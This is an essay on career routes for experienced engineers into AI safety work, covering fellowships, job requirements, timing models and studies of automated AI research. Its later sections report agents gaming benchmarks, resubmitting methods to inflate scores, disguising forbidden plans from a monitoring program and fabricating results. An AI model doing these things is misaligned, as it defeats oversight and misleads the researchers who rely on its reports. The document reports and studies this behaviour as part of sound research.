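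In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described management as the most important role it was hiring for, because a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth. The team had trouble filling the role because it wanted someone who had worked in a research or engineering environment, had managed people and was enthusiastic about its research. An engineering manager from a technology company could already meet the first two requirements.

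Managers may also need less training than engineers who want to do research. yams and colleagues found that organisations often hired Amplifiers with limited experience of AI safety, whereas Iterators from outside the field could need six months or more of extra study. They suggest that Amplifiers who want to learn about the field take an introductory course or, more ambitiously, ARENA. Some growing organisations preferred people with good soft skills and a little knowledge of AI safety to those with strong views on strategy, who might be harder to work with.

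However, safety organisations don't always value experience gained elsewhere. In 2026, interviews were held with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, who had worked for an average of about 15 years, and seven people on the hiring side. Three organisations said they found it hard to interpret credentials from outside AI safety, and some participants had the impression that employers would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If AI timelines average two years, someone who did no safety work during those eight months would lose 28% of the work they could otherwise expect to do.

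Those interviews covered law, policy, operations and other professions as well as technology. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so people having a hard time were probably overrepresented. But their experience fits what employers told MATS. If the best evidence about a candidate comes from someone in the field who has worked with them, an outsider with an excellent record can still lack the evidence employers are looking for.

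A fellowship could supply that reference, and an engineer who needs little guidance would take less of the mentor's time than most fellows. But the engineer would also take a place that could have gone to an applicant who narrowly missed out. The case for attending is weaker if a former colleague now works in AI safety and can vouch for the engineer.

Some experienced engineers could teach in a programme rather than enrol as students. ML4Good, an introductory programme with a technical track, encourages applicants it rejects as overqualified to apply for teaching roles, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*. These engineers would meet people in the field who could later recommend them, and would take over some of the teaching from the mentors and experienced staff who are in short supply.

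## How experienced engineers enter safety work without a programme

Engineers who skip training programmes mostly start by applying for engineering jobs. In 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published the best-known invitation to do so, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other safety organisations had told him the same.

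His explanation was that AI safety had only just become an experimental subject. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was weak, but it might already have had some of the problems people feared in future systems. Researchers could now study those problems and test solutions. The experiments needed custom software, in projects of up to millions of lines of code, and few people in the field knew how to build it.

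Jones suggested that readers apply if they could add a feature to a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work, and if they had a considered view on AI and the future. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety, and some had little or no experience with machine learning papers or distributed systems.

This was much less preparation than people had recommended two years earlier. *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer to a research engineer at an AI safety team* (2019) lists fallbacks for engineers who couldn't get an internship: working in ordinary machine learning first, taking a master's degree, or spending three to six months reproducing published papers. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended Jones's argument to designers, product managers and founders.

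Jones was recruiting, however, and described the post in a message to a mailing list as "a long-form pitch for the role" (Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*). Some readers found the post frustrating. A self-taught web programmer had spent four years looking for a way into the field, and Redwood Research had just received 500 applications for 30 places on a bootcamp. Jones confirmed in the comments that only very good engineers were in short supply.

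### The forms direct work takes

An experienced engineer can contribute directly in several ways:

- *Building research tools.* AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* is a post on the AISI team that maintains Inspect, free software for testing AI models. The engineer might add support for a new kind of model, or fix what breaks during a test of a frontier system.
- *Running evaluations.* METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* involves putting new models through tests, checking the results closely and explaining them to regulators and the public.
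- *Security.* METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* is for someone to contain the AI agents that METR tests. These agents write and run their own code for days, and some are early versions of unreleased models.
- *Preventing misuse.* Anthropic's *Staff Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) was a post for building systems that detect forbidden uses of its models and sometimes block them automatically.
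- *Transferring inside an AI company.* An engineer who already works at an AI company has an advantage, because the companies fill most production jobs internally and colleagues can vouch for the engineer.
- *Open-source work.* AISI's engineers work with outside contributors to Inspect. Anyone can contribute from home, part-time, which suits people who can't move to London or San Francisco.
- *Founding an organisation.* Founders often start as volunteers to show funders that an idea can work. It takes a good understanding of what the field lacks, so it's probably the hardest of these routes for a newcomer.

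### Which jobs require safety experience

Other jobs are closer to research. The *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* job at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is on a team that studies whether tests of AI models are still reliable, for example when a model can detect that it is being tested. Anthropic's alignment science team and AISI's alignment red team also recruit people who are both engineers and researchers. The table compares what employers wanted for these jobs in 2026.

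| Post | Engineering | Safety or AI research |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, research tools | Good Python code, written quickly | Not required |
| METR, security | At least 7 years in security, software or a related field | AI security research is a bonus |
| METR, evaluations | Strong general engineering, speed, attention to detail | Understanding of research is a bonus |
| Anthropic, safeguards | At least 8 years, Python and TypeScript | Experience with abuse detection and attacks on models |
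| AISI, model transparency (engineers) | Production code and systems that support research | Work with large language models at scale |
| Anthropic, alignment science | Significant engineering experience | Some AI research and some knowledge of safety research |
| AISI, alignment red team | Complex projects with language models | At least one substantial project in safety, security or alignment |

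An engineer with ten years in industry could apply for the first three jobs straight away. Someone who has never done a research project could not get the red team job, however good their code. They could do such a project through a fellowship, alone, or at work.

When hiring research scientists for its model transparency team, AISI counts training through MATS or a similar programme in an applicant's favour. Its list for engineers doesn't mention such training but does include open-source contributions. In its 2025 posting *Senior Software Engineer*, METR offered to accept open-source projects or a portfolio in place of the usual seven years' experience. For engineering posts like these, a few months of good public work might help an application as much as a fellowship.

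The skills required have changed since Jones wrote his test. AISI now wants both engineers and scientists on the transparency team to be able to supervise AI agents and check the quality of their work. Code that an engineer could have produced by prompting an agent is weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2021, so applicants may need to show how they checked it.

Job postings are an imperfect guide to who gets hired. AISI and METR both encourage people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement, but an employer with many applicants can choose someone who far exceeds them. An engineer who meets the requirements for METR's evaluation post may lose it to one who also knows the research.

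### The three-month plan

In 2026 an adviser at 80,000 Hours, who had spoken with hundreds of people trying to enter the field, published a plan for doing it quickly. The adviser thinks that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can change field within three months. The plan has these parts, which can overlap:

1. Spend a couple of dozen hours on the essential reading. The aim is to be able to talk for half an hour with someone at a safety conference and leave them thinking that you understand the main problems and a few possible solutions.
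2. Read job postings and try out different kinds of work in small projects that take a weekend or a few evenings.
3. Apply for jobs and fellowships. About a quarter of applications might go to dream jobs, half to the most suitable ones, and the rest to safer jobs that build skills outside the field.
4. Talk to people who do the work, if possible on a visit to San Francisco, London or Washington.
5. Practise on harder projects and publish the results, so that employers can see them and experts can point out mistakes early.

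Twenty-four hours of reading would take only about seven weeks at half an hour a day, or three or four days full-time. The adviser also wants applicants to form opinions from it, and to be able to say how fast they expect AI to progress, which problems matter most as a result, and which organisations have a convincing plan for dealing with them.

The evidence for three months is thin. It is the adviser's own judgement, given without figures for how long clients took. Almost all the clients who found safety work had followed these steps, but that would be true even if most people who followed them failed. A survey of almost 40 safety organisations supports the advice to publish one's work, but it has no data on how long the change takes. Zabel's calculation for the 80,000 Hours podcast also uses three months, but as an assumption.

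Other estimates are longer. A technical newcomer from New Zealand, who now helps teach BlueDot's courses, tells people to expect about a year of learning and job hunting. Jones estimated in the discussion of his 2021 post that a good developer who knew the mathematics but no machine learning would need a few months of full-time study before that gap stopped mattering to employers. Three months seems achievable for an engineer who already has the technical skills for a particular job, but optimistic for one who must also learn machine learning. The adviser also suggests that people without much relevant experience might first need a year in a job outside AI safety.

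Even if the three-month figure is right, that is about as long as a MATS fellowship. The plan's advantage is that engineers can do most of it in the evenings and at weekends, without waiting for a cohort to start or giving up their salary. It also includes applying for fellowships, so engineers don't have to choose between the two routes until they get an offer.

### Why skilled applicants fail

Many experienced people apply for safety jobs and hear nothing more after the first round. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* describes dozens of them whom its author had met at effective altruism conferences. They had typically taken an introductory course, decided to change career and applied for very competitive jobs. Employers rejected them early without giving a reason, even for posts junior to the ones they already held.

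The author attributes this to the applicants' lack of *context*, meaning knowledge of the field's problems, organisations, ideas and history. One highly skilled professional failed in the first round of hiring for chief of staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and couldn't see why, but said "Oh, I get it now" after attending a conference soon afterwards.

Employers look for context partly because they want colleagues who take catastrophic risks seriously and have thought about AI timelines. They also don't want to spend time arguing about basic strategy. For senior posts, the author expects them to prefer a less experienced person with context to an expert without it.

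Some of this is reasonable, since an engineer who doesn't understand why a model might hide its abilities could build a test that misses the problem. But the author's reading list also includes the history of effective altruism and the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which have little to do with building good tests. The more an employer asks about such things, the more it favours people from the same social circle. A reader similarly complained that Jones's question on AI and the future might reward fluent speakers over good engineers. Jones replied that the question was only meant as a self-test.

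The author thinks context matters less for experimental research, information security and operations, and more for theoretical research, fundraising and management. This is encouraging for engineers who want to write code, and it fits the METR and AISI job postings that treat safety knowledge as optional or don't mention it. It is less encouraging for engineering managers, although yams and colleagues found in 2024 that safety organisations often hired managers with limited experience of the field.

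Applicants may also be missing jobs that employers never advertise. The author wouldn't be surprised if employers filled 30–50% of paid posts through referrals, volunteering or small contracts that grew into jobs, or if people raised the money for their own posts. This is a guess, and the 80,000 Hours adviser puts more weight on open applications, because many people get jobs that way and some employers mark work tests without knowing who wrote them. For an engineer with little time, it makes sense both to apply openly and to talk to people in the field. A conversation takes half an hour and might reveal an unadvertised job, whereas an application can take many hours of interviews and tests, with up to six stages for AISI's transparency posts.

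### A week of reading and a weekend workshop

If experienced people lack only context, they might need very little preparation, such as a week of reading and a weekend meeting people in the field. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for Experienced Professionals* describes such a weekend, which the organisers planned for 11–13 September 2026 in Berkeley. Applicants needed a strong career record and a working knowledge of AI safety, for example from a BlueDot course or from following the field's blogs and podcasts. The organisers offered to cover travel, meals and accommodation.

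The workshop's organisers argue that mid-career people usually have useful skills but often don't know the field's priorities, whom to talk to or which of their skills matter. The talks and one-to-one meetings were meant to help with this. The organisers say that these people also often have no free time for long courses and little appetite for financial risk. They planned to tell participants about typical salaries and transition grants, and to hold online sessions and check-ins after the workshop.

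A week of reading plus the Friday of the workshop takes six working days. If transformative AI is two years away on average, someone who could otherwise start safety work immediately would have to become just over 1% more useful to make up for the lost time, compared with 12% for a twelve-week fellowship.

It is much less certain that a weekend would be enough to get a job. The organisers don't promise that it will be, and they hadn't published any results when they announced the event. Their evidence for workshops is testimonials, mostly from people who attended similar events early in their careers and did well. One of the organisers estimates that a student retreat brought him into AI safety three months sooner. That would be a lot to gain from a weekend, but students have fewer commitments than a 45-year-old with a mortgage, and people whose careers didn't change after a retreat are unlikely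 to have written testimonials.

A weekend also can't provide the reference that employers trust most. The organisers report that employers are reluctant to take a chance on people, so a well-informed engineer could still be rejected by every employer.

The format seems best suited to people who want to lead teams, manage operations or found organisations. The organisers say researchers already have a fairly clear series of courses and fellowships, while people in these other roles have almost nothing between BlueDot and a job. A software engineer applying for METR's evaluation post might gain more from spending the same six days using Inspect to build a small evaluation that an employer could review. For security engineers, a seven-day course on protecting frontier AI systems is a more technical option. It ran in London in 2025 and was due to run again in Singapore in 2026.

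### What happened to people who tried

The quickest of these career changes took about three months, but it led to a job outside engineering. A software engineer in France left their job in 2023, at the end of their studies, and volunteered at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. They had seen an advertisement for an internship organising an international policy event but had not applied, because they were no longer a student and had never planned an event. CeSIA's director then personally recommended them for it, and they got the job.

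The work lasted nine months and was the hardest they had ever done. They had little supervision and now advise anyone in the same position to insist on a fixed amount of weekly mentoring before accepting. This case supports the 80,000 Hours adviser's claim that three months can be enough, but volunteering and a friend's recommendation mattered more than engineering skill.

A product manager with more than ten years in finance took 18 months to move into AI safety. They kept their job, studied in the evenings while raising two daughters, and completed a technical project on a BlueDot course. Ten applications led to no interviews. In January 2025 they became a research manager at MATS, on substantially lower pay. Their family needed a steady income, which ruled out short contracts and grants, and keeping the job protected it. But someone who expects to wait two years on average for transformative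 AI would give it a slightly better than even chance of arriving within 18 months.

The third person had been a senior developer for several years and expected to take six months to become a research engineer at an AI company. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes how they began in 2022 but didn't get such a job that year. They had to emigrate after Russia invaded Ukraine, and reading research papers in English was slow. They also spent too much time on theory, though practical engineering suited them better.

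In 2023 they spent 453 hours, or about eleven full-time weeks, on one research project at AI Safety Camp. It led to a workshop paper at a major machine learning conference, but they later thought they should have published what they had much earlier. By contrast, they spent about three weeks building an evaluation for an AISI scheme that pays outsiders for such work, and earned a bounty. They consider this a more significant outcome than anything from MATS or ARENA, both of which took much longer.

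This case is weaker evidence for direct work than it looks. The bounty winner had completed a machine learning safety bootcamp beforehand, so the case doesn't show that an untrained developer could have done the same. Their first piece of advice to their younger self is also to find a structured programme, such as MATS or ARENA, and work hard to be among the best there. The case does suggest choosing projects of one or two months that a senior researcher has approved, with or without a programme.

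Studying alone can also take as long as a fellowship. Another software engineer, with three and a half years' experience, received a grant worth 75% of their salary to learn machine learning and alignment. They studied for about 20 hours a week for five months, or about 430 hours in total, compared with 480 in a twelve-week fellowship, and then won a place at MATS. They might have taken even longer if people at the organisations where they hoped to work hadn't helped them cut unnecessary mathematics from the plan.

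Much of the time goes into applications that are rejected. *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes its author's job search. The author reviewed nearly 120 opportunities and applied for 24 jobs in 2024, then applied for 27 more in the first four months of 2025, and also attended several conferences and courses before finding a role.

All these people succeeded, but someone who applies for 50 jobs, runs out of savings and goes back to a bank has little reason to write about it. One former alignment researcher wrote in a forum comment that they had considered returning to the field by studying machine learning for three months and then applying for engineering jobs. They instead took an ordinary software job as soon as they could, because of the pandemic and the risk to their income. Nobody knows how many such people there are for each success, so these stories show that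 engineers can enter safety work without a programme, but not how likely they are to manage it.

### Whether the work also speeds up AI

Several of the best-paid direct routes are jobs at companies building the systems people fear. In 2021, a reader of Jones's post asked why anyone should believe such work would reduce risk on balance, given the concern that OpenAI had increased it. An engineer who helps an AI company may bring transformative AI closer, leaving less time to prepare.

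It can be hard to tell safety work from other work. In one job posting, Anthropic seeks someone to lead research on reward models, which score an AI model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Anthropic expects the work to improve "both model capabilities and safety". A better reward model can make an AI model more honest and also more useful as a product.

The usual reply is that some safety research requires access to the most capable models, and that methods that work on current systems may help with later ones. This was part of Jones's original case for experiments. It's a good reply for engineers who detect misuse or test models for hidden goals, since that work does little to make a model more capable. It's weaker for those who work on reward models, because the company would want to improve them even if it cared nothing about safety.

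People also reply that the company would otherwise hire someone else. That reduces the harm an engineer could do by joining, but it reduces the good by a similar proportion, so it isn't a reason to take the job.

A rough calculation shows how large the harm might be. Suppose that 10,000 people are advancing AI, 1,000 are working on safety, and two years are left. If one more person of average ability brings transformative AI forward by a ten-thousandth of that time, it arrives 1.75 hours sooner. Each of the 1,000 safety workers loses that time, 73 days in total. An engineer whose every hour advances safety and capabilities equally would therefore contribute two years of safety work while causing the field to lose 73 days of it.

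These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out governments and everyone else who would have less time to prepare. It also assumes an average engineer. An engineer who advanced capabilities ten times as much as average, but safety only an average amount, would cancel the gain. The objection is therefore most serious for exceptional engineers in jobs that mainly improve the product, and they have the most reason to prefer METR, AISI or a team that works only on safeguards. Taking a fellowship first doesn't avoid the problem, because many fellows hope to join the same companies afterwards.

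## Whether safety work is worth more now or later

The break-even calculations treat a year of safety work as equally valuable whenever it happens. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group linked to effective altruism, Toby Ord argued that the timing of work on existential risks could plausibly change its value by a factor of ten. Existential risks are threats of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, and AI was his main example.

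### Ord's five effects

One reason to wait is that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord calls this *nearsightedness*. Somebody who spends a decade on a distant risk may later find that it was the wrong risk or that they studied the wrong part of it. Other people might have done the work anyway, or better tools might have made it easy. For these reasons, Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

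Four effects favour starting early:

- *Course setting* is working out whether a field is heading in the right direction. A correction does more good the sooner it comes.
- *Self-improvement* covers education, better management and anything else that makes a person or organisation lastingly more capable. The earlier it happens, the longer they can use it.
- *Growth* means using labour or money now to get more later, for example by recruiting people who go on to recruit others.
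- *Serial depth* matters when a project has stages that must follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Extra people at the end can't make up for a late start.

Ord concluded that the movement should spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real or to win academic respect and funding.

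A training programme is self-improvement, so by Ord's analysis it should come early. But he counts only improvements that last and need little upkeep, which excludes a skill that AI automates a year after the course ends.

### From thirty years to a few

Ord's conclusion depended on having a long time to prepare. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI.

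Growing the field loses most of its advantage if only a few years are left. If recruiting increases the available labour by 20% a year, an hour spent recruiting yields about 95 hours of labour after 25 years, but only 1.4 hours after two. Improving one's own skills also takes up a larger share of the remaining time. A twelve-week course takes less than 1% of 30 years, but nearly 12% of two.

Nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to wait, because researchers can study many of the problems in working systems. Of the effects he considered, Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of two years at most. If only two years remain, any project with several stages has to start now.

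Ord expected the best career advice to move from movement building, to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and finally to specialist technical work. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, close to the survey's 2040, so by his forecast about half the time has passed. If the average wait is two years, the field should already have reached the last stage. Engineers would still have time for a short course before the work that uses it, but not for a decade of preparation.

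### Fewer people now, or crunch time later

People who think safety work is worth more now often point out how few are doing it. The first people in a field can take the best projects, and each later arrival has less to add. Suppose the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. If the field grows by 35% a year, that value falls by 26% a year.

The opposite view is that safety work will matter most later, when researchers can study the dangerous systems themselves. In one forum discussion, a commenter who thought such systems were at least six years away expected most people to have more than half their impact more than five years from then. The commenter advised most junior people to build skills first, in an ordinary AI job if they couldn't get a safety job or a place in MATS.

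Another commenter replied that safety work loses value as the critical period approaches. A company racing its competitors won't pause to study a new model closely, so the tools for doing that must already exist. A third suggested that the value would rise and then fall. AI would first help each safety researcher do more, and later take over the work. Even then, companies would need many people to supervise the AI.

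### Adding a growth rate to the model

The simple model can include these views. Let the value of a year's work grow at a rate *g*, which is negative if the value is falling. Work done at time *t* is then worth exp(*gt*) times as much as work done today, and the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then is exp(−λ*t*). Multiplying the two gives exp(−(λ − *g*)*t*).

Adding this up over all future time gives 1/(λ − *g*) for an engineer who starts now. For one who trains first it gives *m* × exp(−(λ − *g*)*d*)/(λ − *g*). The two are equal when

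*m* = exp((λ − *g*)*d*)

The formula holds only if *g* is below λ. Otherwise the expected value of future work is infinite, which can't be right. The table uses an average wait of two years, so λ is 0.5.

| Delay | Value rising (*g* = 0.3) | Value constant (*g* = 0) | Value falling (*g* = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 9 months | 1.16 | 1.45 | 1.82 |
| 4 years | 2.2 | 7.4 | 25 |

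The last column matches the example of a field growing by 35% a year. Such growth raises the required gain as much as cutting the average wait for transformative AI from two years to 15 months would. For a twelve-week course, the required gain ranges from 5% to 20% depending on which view is right, and a good course might achieve it whichever view is right. The disagreement matters more for someone who faces a nine-month delay.

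The first column fits the crunch-time view less well than it seems to, because crunch time has no fixed date. Suppose the value of work depends only on how close it is to the arrival of transformative AI. If the hazard rate is constant, an engineer who finishes a course before AI arrives has the same expected wait as on the first day, and so the same prospect of working through crunch time. The multiplier is then exp(λ*d*) again, or 1.12 for twelve weeks, however much more valuable the final months are.

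The idea that safety work matters most in crunch time supports training first only for people who can tell that crunch time isn't close. If transformative AI were certain to come in exactly two years, and only the last six months of work mattered, an engineer could spend up to 18 months on a course without missing any work that mattered. The commenter who recommended building skills had six years in mind, so someone who thinks AI could well automate research in 2027 can't rely on that argument.

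### Months of work now to save days later

Some researchers suspect that most of today's experiments will matter little in themselves. One of them set out the reasoning in a forum post and invited criticism:

1. The models that could cause a catastrophe don't exist yet, so researchers experiment on poor substitutes.
2. About 90% of the real work will happen between the training of the first such model and the company's first internal use of it.
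3. Safety researchers' time will be extremely scarce in that period. Delay might cost the company a billion dollars a day, and it may employ far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now.
4. It is therefore worth spending months today to save days, or even hours, at that point.

Three months of work now that saves three days at crunch time is worthwhile if a day then is worth at least 30 of today's. The work could save time by showing which technique to try first, producing reusable tools such as Inspect, or revealing who is good at what. On this view, much direct work is practice, so it is more like training than people who argue for skipping programmes assume.

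Critics objected that a misleading experiment can be worse than none, since people may go into crunch time confident of something false. Another reader doubted that there would be a clear crunch time, because companies might change a large system one component at a time and notice only much later that the whole had become dangerous.

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues for preparing to automate safety work even though he expects future AI researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He wants a head start of at least a few months, so that each generation of AI can, as soon as it appears, help make the next one safer.

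He also lists work that AI may hardly speed up. It can take months or years to improve physical security, change how an organisation behaves or persuade a company to reserve computing power for safety. Some techniques also have to come before others. A model that detects it is being tested may behave well only for the test, so researchers need a way to identify this behaviour before they can trust their other tests.

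Other projects can wait for better AI agents. One forum commenter gave the example of a large engineering project that would take seven months now but two months if started six months later with better agents. An engineer who waited could spend those six months on ten small projects, and would finish all eleven only a month later than the large one alone would have taken. A security engineer therefore has a stronger reason to start this month than someone planning a long series of routine experiments.

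Following this advice requires correctly predicting which work AI will take over. One interpretability researcher, who worried about working on the wrong thing at the wrong time, admitted having little trust in such forecasts. The researcher also thought it was hard to develop good concepts without running some experiments, even if AI could run them later.

### Which research may speed up first

A forecast on the EA Forum ranks ten research areas by how soon AI would make them ten times faster. The forecaster rated each area on seven factors, including how easily researchers can check results, how much creativity the work takes, and whether progress depends on labour or computing power. The final ratings combined the judgements of the forecaster and three AI models. A higher rating means that AI should speed up the area sooner.

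| Research area | Type | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training and running models efficiently | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Producing and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
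| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

Capabilities research averages 6.45 and safety research 5.21, mainly because capabilities researchers get faster feedback. Someone making a model cheaper to run can measure success immediately, while someone working on alignment theory may not know for years whether they have succeeded. If the forecast is right, safety research will fall further behind when AI progress accelerates, which makes safety work done before then more valuable.

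The forecaster spent about a week on this and asked readers to take it lightly. The choice of weights matters a lot. One reader argued that capabilities research also faces a growing problem, because once AI can do a week's work, testing whether a new system is better may take weeks, whereas many safety experiments can stay short.

Engineers may still have work in an area with a high score. Work there can go ten times faster because each engineer directs a team of agents, which would make a good engineer more valuable. The score doesn't distinguish this from agents replacing engineers.

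### Where automated researchers succeed

Anthropic has tested AI agents on safety research with a measurable goal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, which resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could do with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

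However, when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also looked for shortcuts. On a set of maths problems, they found that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without solving the intended problem.

A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and flattering the user. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. They read the literature, wrote up each idea, trained the model for about half an hour and shared their results. A separate program scored each method and rejected any that significantly harmed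 the model's general abilities.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding graphics processors, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

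The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and improve their ideas, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, whereas the human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better, given more time and stronger incentives.

The team also started 30 runs from a human idea and another 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. The ability to suggest a promising method for a known benchmark may therefore soon be worth little to an engineer. But people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks, which is a large part of research. Wen and colleagues also found that giving each agent a different direction improved results, so the evidence on human guidance is mixed even for measurable problems.

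Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance. In some, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing program. None of these became a reported result, though the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The team first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

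### Where they fail

Agents do much worse when they have to decide what a good answer would look like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. On a scale of one to six, they gave one paper a two and the other a one, both clear rejections.

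The two agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments, and neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

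Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders also disclosed that they were publicly sceptical that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw similar failures. They planned further tests with newer models, which might do better.

Other work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that careful experimentation was their greatest weakness. The agents also fabricated some results, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no fabrication in their final papers. In late October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reported that people still played a pivotal part when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers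 Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given comparable background often didn't reach the key decisions human researchers had made. This is weaker evidence, because the agents' decisions could differ without being worse.

In safety research, bad judgement may go unnoticed until it is too late. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI could produce a convincing but wrong case for deploying a dangerous model even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss. Many experiments may also share a mistaken assumption, and a reviewer who counts them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

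In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but with a sufficiently powerful model, the first sign of one could be a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation, people will still make the hardest judgements: setting targets, deciding whether a result will hold outside the experiment, and judging whether all the evidence together is good enough.

### Which skills lose value

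In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), AISI researcher David Africa predicted that within six to twelve months AI would do nearly all well-specified technical alignment work, such as implementing a published method or running a standard set of tests. He expected more open-ended technical work to follow. He did not expect AI to greatly change, within 18 months, the work of turning a vague worry into a precise question or judging which research directions matter.

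Africa concludes that funders should essentially stop paying for people whose main contribution is implementation. He would rather hire people who have good research judgement, can build tools for agents, or can organise complicated work. This suits an experienced engineering manager better than a strong programmer who has always worked from somebody else's specification. His conclusion also fits what employers told MATS about senior engineers getting more from AI tools.

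The table applies the evidence to skills that an engineer might learn in a programme or on the job.

| Skill | Likely change in value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Implementing a known method | Falls | Agents did all the engineering for two research papers |
| Finding a better method for an existing benchmark | Falls | Agents beat one-shot human ideas within hours |
| Designing tests that are hard to game | Rises | Agents need a target, and they look for shortcuts |
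| Recognising a dead end or a weak experiment | Rises | Agents kept working on poor approaches |
| Checking research done by AI | Rises | There is more of it, and its errors may be hard to see |
| Physical and organisational security | Holds up | Much of the work takes time that AI can't save |

Much of ARENA's curriculum teaches engineers to implement known methods, a skill that is probably becoming less valuable in itself. Someone who has built and trained a model may still be better at noticing when an AI agent has done it badly. Nobody seems to have measured how much hands-on practice that takes. Five weeks could be enough for an experienced engineer, who already knows how software goes wrong.

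A fellowship is more likely to teach judgement if the fellow gets to exercise it. Fellows who choose a question, design the test and decide when to give up are practising what AI agents do badly, but they get little of that practice if they spend twelve weeks implementing a mentor's plan. Before accepting a place, an engineer could ask who will make those decisions and whether fellows use agents for the routine work.

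In the break-even model, if AI halves the advantage of a twelve-week course about every eight months and the average wait is two years, the course must at first make an engineer about 37% more useful, rather than the 12% needed if the advantage lasted. That would be a large gain to expect from a course in writing standard machine learning code, especially for someone who already writes software well.

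Judgement may not stay scarce for long either. Africa acknowledged that progress in reasoning, or better ways of checking alignment claims, could suddenly make it possible to automate more of this work. His 18-month forecast ends in September 2027, the same month LASR's next cohort finishes.
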